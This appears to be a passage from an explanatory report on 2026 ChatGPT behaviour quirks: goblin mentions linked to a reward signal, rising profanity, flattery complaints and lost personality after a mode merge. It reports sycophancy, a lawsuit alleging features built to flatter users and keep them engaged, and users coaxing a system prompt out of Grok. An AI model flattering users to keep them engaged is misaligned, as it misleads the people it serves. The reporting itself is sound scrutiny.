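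Readers of this file had the official text, unlike the Grok users who had to coax a prompt out of the chatbot. It showed that OpenAI expected the model to talk about goblins. Ethan Mollick, an academic who writes about AI, reasoned on 28 April that system prompts are usually as short as possible, so without the line GPT-5.5 would probably mention goblins a lot (Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026)). The text did not indicate the cause. Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’* considered whether the words might be markers planted to detect attacks on the prompt, but suggested that random words would have worked better.

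Users soon produced evidence of the behaviour itself. Barron Roth, a Google employee, posted what appeared to be a search of his chat logs with agents running on GPT-5.5. At least one agent had used "goblin" in several messages in a single day, apparently where a person would write "thingy". Nick Pash, who works on Codex, replied that this was "indeed one of the reasons" for the ban. He also denied that the affair was a marketing gimmick, which some people had suspected.

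LMArena, an outside leaderboard where people compare replies from anonymous models, also checked. It reported that GPT-5.5 did use words such as "gremlin" and "troll" more, and that LMArena had given the model no instruction against them (Mint's *Why did OpenAI ban its Codex AI from talking about ‘goblins’*). LMArena was therefore seeing the model without the ban.

PC Gamer's *After days of speculation over hard-coded anti-goblin bias from OpenAI* dates Wired's report on the instruction to Tuesday 28 April. OpenAI published its explanation the next day. By then it had retired Nerdy and found the reward signal, so publicity cannot have prompted those fixes, although it very probably prompted the explanation. The post included a command that starts Codex with the goblin lines deleted. The command was partly a joke, but it let anyone run the same request with and without the ban and count how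 often creatures were mentioned. xAI, by contrast, had asked people to accept its ablation results without checking them.

### Swearing, flattery and lost personality

In August 2026 users noticed that ChatGPT had started to swear. TechRadar's *ChatGPT has started dropping unexpected f-bombs* describes a chat about a television series in which ChatGPT used the f-word to describe a character's actions. The journalist had earlier written "God damn" but nothing stronger. His colleagues had noticed the same thing, and he quickly found two Reddit threads about it. Jordan News' *ChatGPT uses profanity more frequently as users notice sudden shift* relays examples from Business Insider, including a recipe with an expletive in its entry for thinly sliced green onions.

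The reports roughly coincided with a change of default model for free users, from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Luna. OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) announced that change on 6 August along with a retuned model for paying users, so the timing cannot establish which update, if either, was responsible. Swear words are as easy to count as mentions of goblins, as long as the count excludes conversations in which the user swore first. OpenAI declined to comment and has published no count.

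In November the evaluation company Vals reported on swearing by AI models more generally. According to TechSpot's *Newer AI models are swearing more, and it usually means they're failing* (2026), Connor Frank, who wrote the report, told The Economist that "Models swear when stuck, and mostly to themselves." That does not obviously fit a recipe for green onions, which was written to a user and gave the model little to get stuck on.

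In September some users also complained that ChatGPT was as sycophantic as ever, but a reporter's five tests contradicted them (TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’*). Five tests by one person could easily miss a habit that depends on the subject or appears only in long conversations.

On 29 October OpenAI updated GPT-6 Luna, the model for free users and subscribers to its cheap Go plan, to give shorter answers with less flattery. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos* (2026) reports the results of OpenAI's own tests. Replies to a set of health questions became about 12% shorter, and the new version made more factual errors than the one from three weeks earlier on all six of OpenAI's measures. Its score on a mental health test fell from 51.73 to 48.68. That drop is probably real, since the new score has a standard error of about one point and the old score's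 is presumably similar.

OpenAI said the update was meant partly to reduce flattery, but it published no comparative results or sample conversations on this, as the German site Mixed pointed out. The public can therefore see how much accuracy the model lost but not whether it became less flattering. OpenAI may well have figures on flattery, because it has promised since April 2025 to test for sycophancy before each release.

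Users also have less to cite when they complain about tone, because OpenAI rewrote its Model Spec in October and dropped most of the detailed style rules. Tone is now meant to follow each person's preferences (Tom's Guide's *Vous trouvez ChatGPT trop lèche-bottes ?*). Arizona's attorney general had sued the company on 14 October, alleging that it concealed features that made ChatGPT unusually flattering to keep people, including minors, using it.

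In late November users complained instead that ChatGPT had lost its personality. OpenAI had begun to merge the Chat and Work modes for a small group of paying users and had asked for their feedback. TechRadar's *‘Every bit of personality I worked hard to craft is completely gone’* takes its title from a Reddit post by one of them. When the reporter asked "How are you?", Chat mode gave a chatty answer with an emoji, and Work mode gave a polite one without.

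The same user complained of lost personality, which is as hard to measure as overfamiliarity was a year earlier, and of constant offers beginning "would you like me to…". A user with saved conversations from before and after the merge could count how often that phrase appears. In May, OpenAI had said GPT-5.5 Instant would drop unnecessary follow-up questions (MacRumors' *ChatGPT Is Smarter, More Accurate, and Less Obsessed With Emojis After Upgrade* (2026)).
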